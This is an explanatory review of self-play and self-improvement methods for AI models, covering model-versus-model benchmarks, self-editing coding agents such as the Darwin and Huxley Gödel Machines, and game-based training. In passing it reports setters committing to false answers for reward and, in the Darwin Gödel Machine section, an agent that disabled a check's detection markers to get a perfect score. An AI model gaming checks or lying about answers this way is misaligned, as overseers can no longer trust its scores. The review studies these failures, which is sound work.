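Suppose four solvers report 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Each report is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so the variance is 0.16 and the setter earns 0.64. If all four had reported 0.9, the setter would have earned nothing. If the committed answer is 1, the first two solvers lose 0.01 each and the other two lose 0.81 each. A solver that always reports 0.5 loses 0.25 whatever the answer.

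The protocol puts each model's setting rewards and solving losses on a common scale, then combines them into a score. Every five rounds, it makes the leading models more likely to be solvers, which encourages setters to look for questions that distinguish between the best models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both kinds of game, and GPT-4o mini came last.

### How a setter can cheat

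A setter could stump every solver by asking what number it is thinking of. SKATE and The Token Games rule out the simplest version of this trick because the solver can read the whole program, and the judge in MathDuels should reject such a question. In SepaRank, a solver that can't know the answer should report 0.5, and if every solver does, the setter earns nothing.

That defence works only if solvers report low confidence when they are guessing. If four solvers report 0.5 and one overconfident solver reports 0.95, the setter earns 0.13. GPT-4o mini leaned confidently towards the wrong answer 40% of the time, and its average loss of 0.388 was higher than if it had always reported 0.5. Claude Opus 4.8 with its programs had an average loss of only 0.086.

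A related trick is to set a puzzle that only the setter can solve. For example, the setter can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, which are very hard to recover from the product. SKATE avoids this by asking only for a program's output, so the setter has no input to hide. SepaRank again relies on solvers reporting 0.5. MathDuels has no rule against such puzzles, but when Xu and colleagues let four setters run code while writing problems, the failure rate hardly changed (21.8% against 21.1%).

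The Token Games is the most exposed to puzzles that can't be solved without already knowing the answer, because every puzzle asks for a hidden input. GPT-5.4 used hashing, which scrambles an input so that it's impractical to recover, in 48.3% of its puzzles. To check that the puzzles were solvable, Henniger and Poesia had each setter try its own puzzles again without its notes. Either the setter or its opponent solved 95.0% of the valid puzzles.

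But the opponent had already solved most of those puzzles in the duel. Of the 2,090 that an opponent failed to solve, the setters solved 1,611 on the second try, which leaves about 23% that nobody solved without the notes. Some of these may be very hard, but the defence is much weaker than the 95.0% figure makes it look.

Setters can also give a false answer, by accident or on purpose. In SKATE the sandbox supplies the answer instead of the setter. In The Token Games a setter whose solution is wrong loses the round, which happened with 28.2% of the puzzles. In MathDuels the judge corrects the answer and caps the setter's credit for that problem at the average difficulty of the problems the setter answered correctly.

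SepaRank grades solvers against the committed answer, even if the program returns the other one. About 13% of the commitments in the program games were false, and these earned 2.4 times the reward of true ones. Presumably some solvers went with the program's output while others guessed that the commitment was false, which split the panel. According to arxiviq, the winner, GPT-5.5, committed to a false answer 41% of the time. Grading against the program's real output would probably remove most of the incentive to commit to false answers. But a question in plain English, such as one model's question about whether 2 + 2 equals 4, to which it committed "no", has no output to check.

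A reward for disagreement also encourages setters to bundle problems. If a setter joins ten of the easy problems above and requires ten correct answers, the pass rates fall to about 60% and 35%, and the gap grows from 5 points to 25. The setter earns more for the larger gap, but separating the two solvers now takes about 30 bundles, or 300 easy problems, when 220 would have been enough individually.

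### Do these rankings measure ability?

The main evidence is that they resemble other rankings. Henniger and Poesia compared their ratings with scores on five benchmarks that people wrote or built from human work:

| Benchmark | Models | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (expert questions) | 14 | 0.69 | 0.26 to 0.91 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 13 | 0.84 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
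| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 14 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.90 |
| TextQuests (text adventures) | 14 | 0.77 | 0.31 to 0.96 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 17 | 0.77 | 0.42 to 0.93 |

With so few models, the true correlations could be anywhere from modest to nearly perfect. After a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, five of the paper's 15 correlations, which include separate ones for setting and solving, have p-values above 0.05, although the paper claims that all 15 remain significant.

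SepaRank's correlation with an average of other benchmarks was 0.94, and its correlations with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.61 to 0.95, but these figures come from at most 11 models. With a sample that small, its correlation of 0.70 with the maths competition AIME is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Gould and colleagues also report moderate to strong correlations for SKATE, but from only six models.

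All these samples mix strong models with much weaker ones, and almost any sensible test would put GPT-4o below GPT-5.4. Ordering the strongest models is harder, and the rankings differ. The Token Games puts GPT-5.4 about 300 points above GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 does better on four of the five benchmarks in the table and comes first in SepaRank's program games by a statistically clear margin. However, SepaRank ran its models with little or no reasoning, while The Token Games mostly allowed the maximum.

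Most of GPT-5.4's lead in The Token Games comes from setting puzzles rather than solving them. The two models solved 98.9% and 97.6% of the valid puzzles they faced, but won 60.4% and 38.2% of the rounds in which they set the puzzle.

There is decent evidence that puzzle-writing is a real skill. Henniger and Poesia gave the puzzles to three models outside the duels, and ranking the setters by these models' average failure rates gave almost the same order as the duels, with a correlation of 0.99. Skill at setting puzzles was also closely related to skill at solving them, with a correlation of 0.81. But the two skills don't always go together. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.5% of the valid puzzles it faced but won only 1.8% of its rounds as a setter.

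The link between solving problems and setting them looks weaker in MathDuels, where the published ratings give a rank correlation of about 0.6. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh of 19 at solving and last at setting, while Gemini 3 Flash on low reasoning effort ranked last at solving and eighth at setting. Each model set only 30 problems, so noise probably explains some of the difference.

These scores also depend on the problems a model writes. GPT-5.5 on low effort solved 89.3% of the valid puzzles in The Token Games, the fifth-best result, but its rating was fourteenth because 66.4% of its own puzzles came with a wrong solution. In SepaRank's program games, Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-lowest solving loss but finished fifth overall. It put comments in 92% of its programs, often explaining what the code did, so the solvers tended to agree.

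An improvement loop that selects on the combined score could favour models that hide their reasoning or lie about their answers. It seems safer to choose which solvers survive by their solving rating, and to use the setting rating only to decide which models write the next problems.

### Can weaker models rank stronger ones?

Gould and colleagues argue that weaker models can write questions that separate stronger ones. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5 play SKATE, then gave the resulting questions to two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The questions clearly separated the two. The order stayed much the same when Sonnet 3.5 and then Sonnet 4 joined the game and also set questions.

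This works because a setter in SKATE doesn't need to know the answer. A weak model can write a program whose output it can't predict, and running the program in the sandbox still gives the answer. The result therefore doesn't carry over to questions that need someone to judge the answer. It also covers only one pair of stronger models, and Sonnet 4 was far ahead of the rest. Gould and colleagues concede that a model with a code-running tool could easily answer these questions, and two such models would tie.

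The later tournaments suggest that weak setters run out of useful problems. In The Token Games, only 13 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 691 valid puzzles stumped an opponent, compared with 431 of GPT-5.4's 670. Xu and colleagues looked at the three best solvers from before Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 joined MathDuels. Of the problems that the two newcomers wrote, 27.6% beat at least one of those three, compared with 8.0% of everyone else's. (They count 275 problems by the newcomers, although each model wrote only 30 in the main tournament, so this comparison seems to use a larger set.)

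Weak setters can probably rank solvers somewhat stronger than themselves if a machine supplies the answers. But as the solvers improve, more of the problems will be ones they all solve, so a loop that keeps the same setters will eventually stop separating solvers, much as a fixed problem set does.

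## Keeping the variants that score highest

Selection can improve a solver without changing its model. The variants can differ only in the program around the model, which includes the instructions the model receives, the tools it can call and the order in which it works. A coding agent (a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code) can make these changes itself, because its own program is also code.

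The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, a theoretical paper from 2003 about a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for a real coding agent, so recent systems test each rewrite on a benchmark instead:

```
archive = [first agent, with its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = choose an agent from the archive
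    child  = parent edits a copy of its own code
    score  = test child on the benchmark
    if child still works:
        add child and its score to the archive
return the best agent in the archive
```

The systems differ mostly in how they choose the parent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA, 2025) has the agent with the best benchmark result write the next edit.

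### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each round, a second model (OpenAI's o1) reads the log of a task that the agent chosen as parent failed, and proposes one general improvement, phrased as a request to a software engineer. The parent then carries out the request on its own code.

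Each child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and moves on to a larger set if it can still edit code. Any child that passes this check joins the archive, however low its score. About half of the children passed.

The archive keeps weaker agents because an edit that lowers an agent's score at first can still lead to a better one later. For example, a new tool might confuse an agent until a later edit explains how to use it. The best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, and a search that kept only the top scorer would have discarded both.

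Parents are drawn at random, with weights that favour high scores and few children:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\text{score} - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + \text{working children}}$$

With three agents in the archive, the chances might look like this:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 65% |
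| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 11% |

A has the best score, but B is more likely to be chosen because A already has four children. C can still be chosen because the weight never reaches zero.

After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best human-written open-source agent with checked results scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. These tasks come from only three projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy). On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, it rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full-benchmark result is the better estimate because the highest of many scores on a small set is partly luck.

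The winning agents had better editing tools, which could show selected lines and replace specific text. They also made several attempts at a task and used another model call to pick the best one. Some of the improvement therefore comes from spending more on each task. Zhang and colleagues say the higher-scoring agents cost more to run, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

### Does the archive matter?

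Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in the last row keeps the latest agent even when it is worse than its parent, so it doesn't select on score at all, which makes its result weaker evidence for an archive than it looks. The second row is a fairer test. The archive does better in that comparison too, but by a smaller margin, and on Polyglot the difference is 4 problems out of 50. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result seems repeatable. The repeat runs didn't include the other versions.

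In the third row, an editor that never improves still raised the SWE-bench score from 20% to 39%. Ordinary trial and selection can therefore produce most of the gain, and letting the improved agents write the edits adds the rest. The comparison isn't quite fair, because both versions ran for the same number of rounds but on different budgets. A full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version in the third row. But that version's progress had slowed early, so more money might not have closed the gap.

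### Do the edits carry over?

A new editing tool should help other models as well, unless it only compensates for a weakness of the model that the search used. Zhang and colleagues put different models into the first agent and the best agent and compared them:

| Search | Model swapped in | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
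| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, tested with o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, tested with o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper concludes that the improvements generalise across models. That seems right for the SWE-bench agent, but the Polyglot agent gained only about one point with either Claude model. Perhaps its edits mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had and Claude didn't.

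The SWE-bench agent also did well on Polyglot, scoring 28.9%, nearly as much as the agent from the Polyglot search. The Polyglot agent gained less on SWE-bench, rising from 20.0% to 24.5%. When o1 diagnosed failures, it was given SWE-bench's private tests, so an agent could in principle have ended up with answers written into its code. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs and edits, and memorised SWE-bench answers would not have raised the agent's score on Polyglot.

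In a separate experiment, the search produced an agent that cheated. The aim was to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had never called, and an automatic check scored each agent on this. After only two edits, one agent got a perfect score by disabling the markers the check needed to detect these false claims. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 honestly, but a search that kept only the top scorer would have kept the cheating agent instead.

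### Judging a parent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that agents with high scores will also produce good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by taking finished searches and comparing the score used to choose parents with the best score that any of an agent's descendants later reached. An agent's own score was a poor guide to how its descendants would do. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and on Polyglot it was 0.27 for SICA and 0.38 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

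Their remedy is to pool the results of an agent and all its descendants, which together form its subtree:

$$\text{pooled success rate} = \frac{S}{S + F}$$

Here *S* is the number of problems solved anywhere in the subtree, and *F* is the number failed. Suppose two parents have two children each:

| Parent | Own result | Children's results | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10, 3 of 10 | 13/30 = 43% |
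| B | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10, 8 of 10 | 20/30 = 67% |

B is the better parent, although A scored higher itself. B's children are also candidates, and the one that solved 8 of 10 has a pooled rate of 80%, based on only 10 results. The pooled rate of an agent without children is its own score, so the method can't identify an agent as a promising parent until it has descendants.

The Huxley–Gödel Machine picks parents by Thompson sampling. It draws a random success rate for each candidate from the range that the candidate's results make plausible, then picks the candidate with the highest draw. It picks candidates with good records most often, but a candidate with few results can still be picked because its range is wide.

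Between A and B alone, B would win about 96% of the draws early in a search. If the draws used only the parents' own results, A would win about two-thirds of them. As the budget runs down, the machine narrows the ranges, so the candidates with the best records win even more often.

The pooled rate correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing that descendant to avoid circularity. Agents with more test results count for more in these figures. With equal weights, the advantage over SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly disappears on SWE-bench (0.51, against 0.44 and 0.41) but grows on Polyglot. Each method's figure also seems to come from its own search, so the three correlations cover different agents.

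### Spending fewer tests on bad variants

The Huxley–Gödel Machine also saves on testing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a new agent that fails nine problems in a row can still use up further tests. Wang and colleagues instead assign one problem at a time, again by Thompson sampling, so agents that are doing well get tested more. The search adds a new agent only when

$$(\text{number of test results})^{0.6} \geq \text{number of agents}$$

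This allows about 16 agents after 100 results and about 55 after 800. At the end, the machine estimates each agent's success rate cautiously, using the low end of its plausible range, and returns the agent with the highest estimate. An agent that solved 45 out of 60 problems would therefore beat one that solved 3 out of 3.

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same first agent and a budget of 800 test results:

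| System | SWE-bench | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley–Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two problems on each benchmark, which could easily be chance. The time saving is much clearer, although some of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from the pooled rate.

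The table also shows that the Darwin Gödel Machine improved again when another group ran it with different models, gaining 13 points on SWE-bench and 7 on Polyglot. These gains are smaller than the original ones, but the initial agent was stronger this time.

In a longer search with 8,000 test results, the Huxley–Gödel Machine raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4% on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search hadn't used, the improved agent scored 40.1% and the original agent scored 34.8%. Wang and colleagues describe the result as human-level because the improved agent scored 48.8% on those 207 tasks when run with GPT-5, while the best human-designed entry scored 48.3%. But the scores differ by only one task, and the human-designed entry used a different model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

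Replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 added 8.7 points on those unseen tasks, while the whole search had added 5.3. The model still limits what the improved program can do.

### Beyond coding

A coding agent that gets better at its benchmark should also get better at editing itself, since both are coding, but a program that gets better at reviewing research papers doesn't become a better programmer. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two agents in one program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent edits the whole program, including its own code. At first the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code, and it can replace that instruction with a better procedure.

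They tried this on two kinds of task at once. One was predicting whether machine learning conferences had accepted a paper. The other was writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The median test scores over five runs were:

| Program | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, coding version | 0.0 | 0.0 |
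| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents did about as well as the version that people had adapted by hand (the differences weren't statistically significant). Its advantage is that nobody had to adapt it. The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review overstates the improvement, because the first program scored 0.0 by giving its answers in the wrong format. If about half the papers had been accepted, guessing in the right format would score around 0.5.

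The robot test is harder to dismiss. During the search, the programs wrote rewards for walking forward, but in the final test they had to write rewards for getting the robot's body as high as possible. Hyperagents nearly always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted version often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

Zhang and colleagues then moved the evolved programs to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. Over 50 rounds, the score rose from 0.0 to 0.630 with the evolved meta agent held fixed, but stayed at 0.0 with the original meta agent. Moving only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for moving only the task agent, so the benefit evidently came mainly from skill at making edits. The evolved meta agents had started keeping records of past scores and notes on what had worked.

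The first maths grader also failed because of its output format, so some of the transferred skill may just be finding and fixing that kind of fault. In a longer test of 200 rounds, where the meta agent could keep changing, a search from scratch reached 0.610 and one that started from the evolved programs reached 0.640, but that difference wasn't significant either. The earlier experience seems to give the search a faster start, but whether it leads to a better result isn't clear.

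A security paper, *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), reports an accidental answer-key leak in both Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The leak makes the published scores less certain, though it doesn't prove that any agent used the answers. The paper also found that three open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken edits in Hyperagents, so its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, Wang and colleagues used open Qwen3-Coder models for all their Polyglot runs, and every system improved.

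### What it costs, and why it stalls

The $22,000 run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks. Most of the money probably went to testing. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and about 41 of the 80 new agents were tested on that many, for a total of roughly $14,000. Testing costs depend heavily on the benchmark and the model. Running 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost only $5.

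The search needs differences between scores, however large the budget. If every agent scores the same, the first part of the parent formula is the same for all of them, so the choice of parent depends only on how many children each agent has. The search can still make edits, but it can't identify which ones helped.

Selecting by score can fail to separate variants at the bottom of the scale. With the original meta agent on maths grading, 50 rounds usually produced nothing that scored above zero. It can also fail near the top. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula gives almost equal weights to agents that score 90% and 95% (0.982 and 0.989 before counting children), although the second makes half as many mistakes. Hyperagents partly fixes this by replacing the fixed 0.5 in the formula with the average of the three best scores.

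Small differences are also hard to detect in the middle of the scale. Telling an agent that solves 53% of problems from one that solves 50% takes about 2,200 problems, by the formula for separating two solvers, and SWE-bench Verified has 500. A search that tests each agent on 60 problems will often choose between agents of similar ability by luck.

One response is to add another signal. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses a reviewer agent that evolves along with the coding agent. Another response is to change the problems. Zhang and colleagues list the fixed set of tasks as a limitation of Hyperagents and suggest generating new tasks that adapt to what the agents can do.

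## Training on wins and losses against other solvers

The searches above changed only the program around a model. Improving the model itself requires using contest results to update its weights.

REINFORCE, the simplest method for training on wins and losses, makes every move in a won game slightly more likely and every move in a lost game slightly less likely. A win doesn't show which moves were responsible for it, so some bad moves become more likely because the player won anyway. Over thousands of games, though, bad moves turn up more often in losses, so their probability falls.

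The method follows from a line of calculus. Let π(y) be the probability that the model plays the sequence of moves *y*, and let R(y) be the result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The average result is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all sequences. Since ∇π = π∇log π, its gradient with respect to the weights (treating the opponent as fixed) is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

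The trainer plays a batch of games, multiplies the gradient for each game by its result, and averages the products. Suppose a poker model has a single weight *w* and bluffs with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At *w* = 0 it bluffs half the time. If it bluffs and wins, a step of size 0.4 moves *w* to 0.2, and it bluffs 55% of the time. If it loses instead, *w* moves to −0.2, and it bluffs 45% of the time.

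Trainers usually subtract the expected result from the actual one and use the difference, the "advantage", in place of R. This makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. A solver that wins 90% of its games and loses the rest has an average result of 0.8, so a win counts for only 0.2 and a loss for −1.8. A solver that always wins has an advantage of zero in every game and learns nothing, so solvers need opponents that they beat only some of the time.

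### Playing the latest version

Self-play supplies such opponents for free, because a copy of the solver is always exactly as strong as the solver. AlphaZero, from 2017, started with random weights and the rules of the game. For each position, its network outputs a probability for every move, *p*, and a predicted result, *v*. A search then looks several moves ahead and produces better move probabilities, π. After the game, training reduces

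$$\text{loss} = (z - v)^2 - \sum_{a} \pi_a \log p_a$$

where *z* is the final result and the sum runs over the moves *a*. (The full loss also has a small penalty on large weights.) The first term improves the prediction, and the second teaches the network to choose at a glance what the search chose after looking ahead. The improved network then makes the next search better. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero promoted a new version only after it had won at least 55% of a test match, rather like Samuel's checkers program. AlphaZero dropped the test and simply played its latest weights.

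That worked in chess, shogi and Go, but it can fail elsewhere. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about a program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II, explains the problem with rock-paper-scissors. Training against a player that favours rock produces one that favours paper, which leads to scissors and then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but none is better than the first. The solver also forgets, because the version that has learned scissors no longer practises against rock.

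One remedy, fictitious self-play, picks opponents equally from all of the solver's past versions. In rock-paper-scissors, the solver then faces each throw about equally often, and no single throw wins on average. But after a long run, most past versions are easy to beat, and the solver learns very little from games against them.

### Choosing opponents by difficulty

AlphaStar therefore favoured the opponents it was losing to. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the weight of an opponent that the solver beats with probability *x* as

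$$f(x) = (1 - x)^p$$

It also gives an alternative, x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength. With three past versions, the shares of games would be:

| Win rate against opponent | (1 − x)² | 1 − x | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 7% | 21% |
| 50% | 23% | 33% | 58% |
| 10% | 76% | 60% | 21% |

The squared rule assigns three-quarters of the games to the opponent that usually beats the solver. This is a good way to find and fix a weakness, but if the solver almost never wins, it will learn little from most of those games.

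In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared ways of choosing training opponents in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. Playing only the current version of the agent gave an Elo rating of 1519. A half-and-half mix of the current version and difficulty-weighted past versions gave 1540, which is hardly better, but including past versions reduced forgetting. The lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training, was about 70% with past versions included and 46% with the current version as the only opponent. Playing only past versions also prevented forgetting, but learning was slow, and the rating was 1273 with difficulty weighting and 1143 without.

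The full system was a league with three kinds of agent. Main agents were trained to beat every agent in the league. Main exploiters played only the current main agents, to find weaknesses that the main agents would then have to fix. League exploiters were trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. An exploiter could be useful even if it won with a single trick and lost to everyone else. In the simplified setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824.

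Twelve AlphaStar agents trained for 44 days on 32 specialised chips each, producing almost 900 saved players. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Only part of this strength came from the league, because the agents had first learned to imitate human games, which already put them above 84% of players. Training without any human data gave a rating of only 149 in the simplified setting. The human opponents didn't know who they were playing, so, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, the games don't show how AlphaStar would fare against people who could study it and play it repeatedly.

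Later work often keeps the weighting but not the league. In one version of the training in *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, the solver plays 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against saved versions, favoring those it loses to. It regularly plays extra games to update its win rates. Without these, an opponent that the solver once beat every time would keep a weight near zero even after the solver could no longer beat it.

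A small test in *Syllabus* (2024), a software library for training curricula, found no difference between plain self-play, uniform history and weighted history in a laser-tag game. However, the test scored the trained agents against an opponent that moved at random, so forgetting a subtle strategy would hardly affect their results.

### When a varied population escapes the circle

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that plain self-play worked for AlphaZero, while AlphaStar needed a league, because their games differ in how much circular winning (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) they have at each level of skill. The paper compares a game to a spinning top, with skill as height and the amount of circular winning as width. The top is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everybody, wide in the middle, where many styles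 counter one another, and narrow again near perfect play.

They prove that the middle can be very wide. Two Go players could use their first stones as a code to send each other a number, then look up both numbers in a table and play to win or lose as the table specifies. The table can hold any pattern of results, including a single circle in which each strategy beats the next. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 bits of code, so it contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, so the proof shows that such circles exist but not that a training run will encounter them.

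Training against a population of solvers helps keep a solver from cycling between strategies without improving. For example, a game might have several levels, each with its own rock, paper and scissors, where every strategy beats all those on lower levels. A solver that only has to beat its latest version can cycle through the three lowest-level strategies forever. If it has to beat all three, it must find a strategy from a higher level.

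The rule for accepting newcomers also matters. If a newcomer only has to win on average and the population holds only rock and paper, a second copy of paper qualifies, because it beats rock and draws with paper. Once the population holds rock, paper and scissors, every strategy in the lowest layer averages zero, so none of them qualifies. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, in games with such layers, training reaches the top if each newcomer beats every member of the population and the population is at least as large as the widest layer it still has to pass through.

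They tested the idea on samples of about 1,000 strategies per game, taken from search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. Starting from the weakest strategies, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest available strategy that beat the population on average. In real games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, small populations kept cycling through the same strategies, while populations above a certain size almost always reached the best strategy. No population was large enough in an artificial game where strategies beat one another in cycles at every level of skill, but a single opponent was enough in an artificial game without such cycles.

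The account also explains why a strong start helps. A solver that starts high up, because it searches ahead or has imitated good players, is already past the widest part of the spinning top. AlphaZero, which searched before every move, fits this account, but Czarnecki and colleagues assumed the account was right when they inferred where such programs sit on the spinning top.

It's harder to use in practice, because nobody can tell how wide a large game is without searching all of it, and the experiments picked strategies from a list instead of training weights. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found many circles at ratings between 1300 and 1700, which supports the general shape. But the smallest population that worked wasn't always the same size as the largest cluster of strategies that beat one another.

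### Evolving programs to beat all earlier champions

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tried a simple version of playing against past opponents in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more small programs, called "warriors", share a computer's memory and try to crash each other by overwriting instructions. The language model GPT-4.1 mini writes and edits the warriors. The model's weights never change, so this is selection rather than training, but it addresses the same question about opponents.

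The first round evolves a warrior to beat a given starting program. Each later round evolves one to do well against all the earlier champions at once, or only the last few in some runs. At every time step, the warriors still running split a fixed reward. In a fight between two, a warrior that crashes its opponent halfway through and survives to the end earns 1.5 points to the opponent's 0.5. Within a round, the search groups warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they touch, and keeps the best one in each group. Results were worse without this grouping, especially in later rounds.

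A single round of evolution produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written programs, and for 283 of those programs, at least one evolved warrior won or drew. But the average evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% of the programs. A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt, without evolution, beat 1.7%.

They then ran many rounds from each of 96 human-written starting programs and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. On average, champions from later rounds beat or drew with a larger share of these warriors. One of the better champions beat 80.1% outright, but they picked it as an example, so it shouldn't be compared with the 27.9% average. *Digital Red Queen*, a summary by Sakana AI, the company behind some of the work, presents this as a way to get robust programs without training on the human-written test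 set.

Generality grew, but it's less clear that the long history caused it. Generality also grew when each round faced only the previous champion. Every round also started from the earlier champions, so later warriors came from much more total search. A control for this would spend the same total search on one fixed opponent, which the single-round baseline doesn't do. There is clearer evidence that the long history reduced circles, since going from one past opponent to the full history cut the number of three-way circles among champions by 77%.

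Champions from different runs also came to perform more alike against the human-written warriors, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of wings in different animals. This convergence was weak and visible only across many runs.

### Does playing games improve reasoning?

Skill at Core War or StarCraft has limited use in itself. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models that train on simple games also get better at maths and science questions. One model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a trading game, writing out its reasoning before each move. The REINFORCE algorithm then made the model more likely to produce the winning side's text and less likely to produce the losing side's.

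Because one side may have a built-in advantage, Liu and colleagues kept a separate expected result *b* for each game and role, updated after every game:

$$b \leftarrow \alpha b + (1 - \alpha)R \qquad \text{advantage} = R - b$$

If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3, a win counts for 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without a separate average for each player, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its moves, and its benchmark scores fell.

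After 400 training steps, the average scores on eight benchmarks were:

| Model | Before | Imitating expert games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions or working through problems, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two had already had such training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning to write out a solution and finish with a clear answer, which models also learn in ordinary training. Training on the poker game alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4, so the other two games added little.

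The game results support the same conclusion. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-play model won 59.5% of its games across six types, three of them new to it. An instruction-tuned model with no game training won 57.6%, and the base model won 18.7%.

Liu and colleagues have an answer to one version of this objection. Some models improve at maths even when their rewards are random, according to earlier research, so perhaps any training would have helped. But training against an opponent that moved at random made the model worse, and training against fixed opponents helped less than self-play. They think a fixed opponent stops being useful once the model has learned to exploit it, but the evidence for this is thin. The model's win rate against its fixed Gemini opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, which could equally reflect real learning, and it was still losing some games. In self-play,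 the model won a steady 50 to 52% of games against a slightly older version of itself, which is roughly what we'd expect whether it was improving quickly or not at all.

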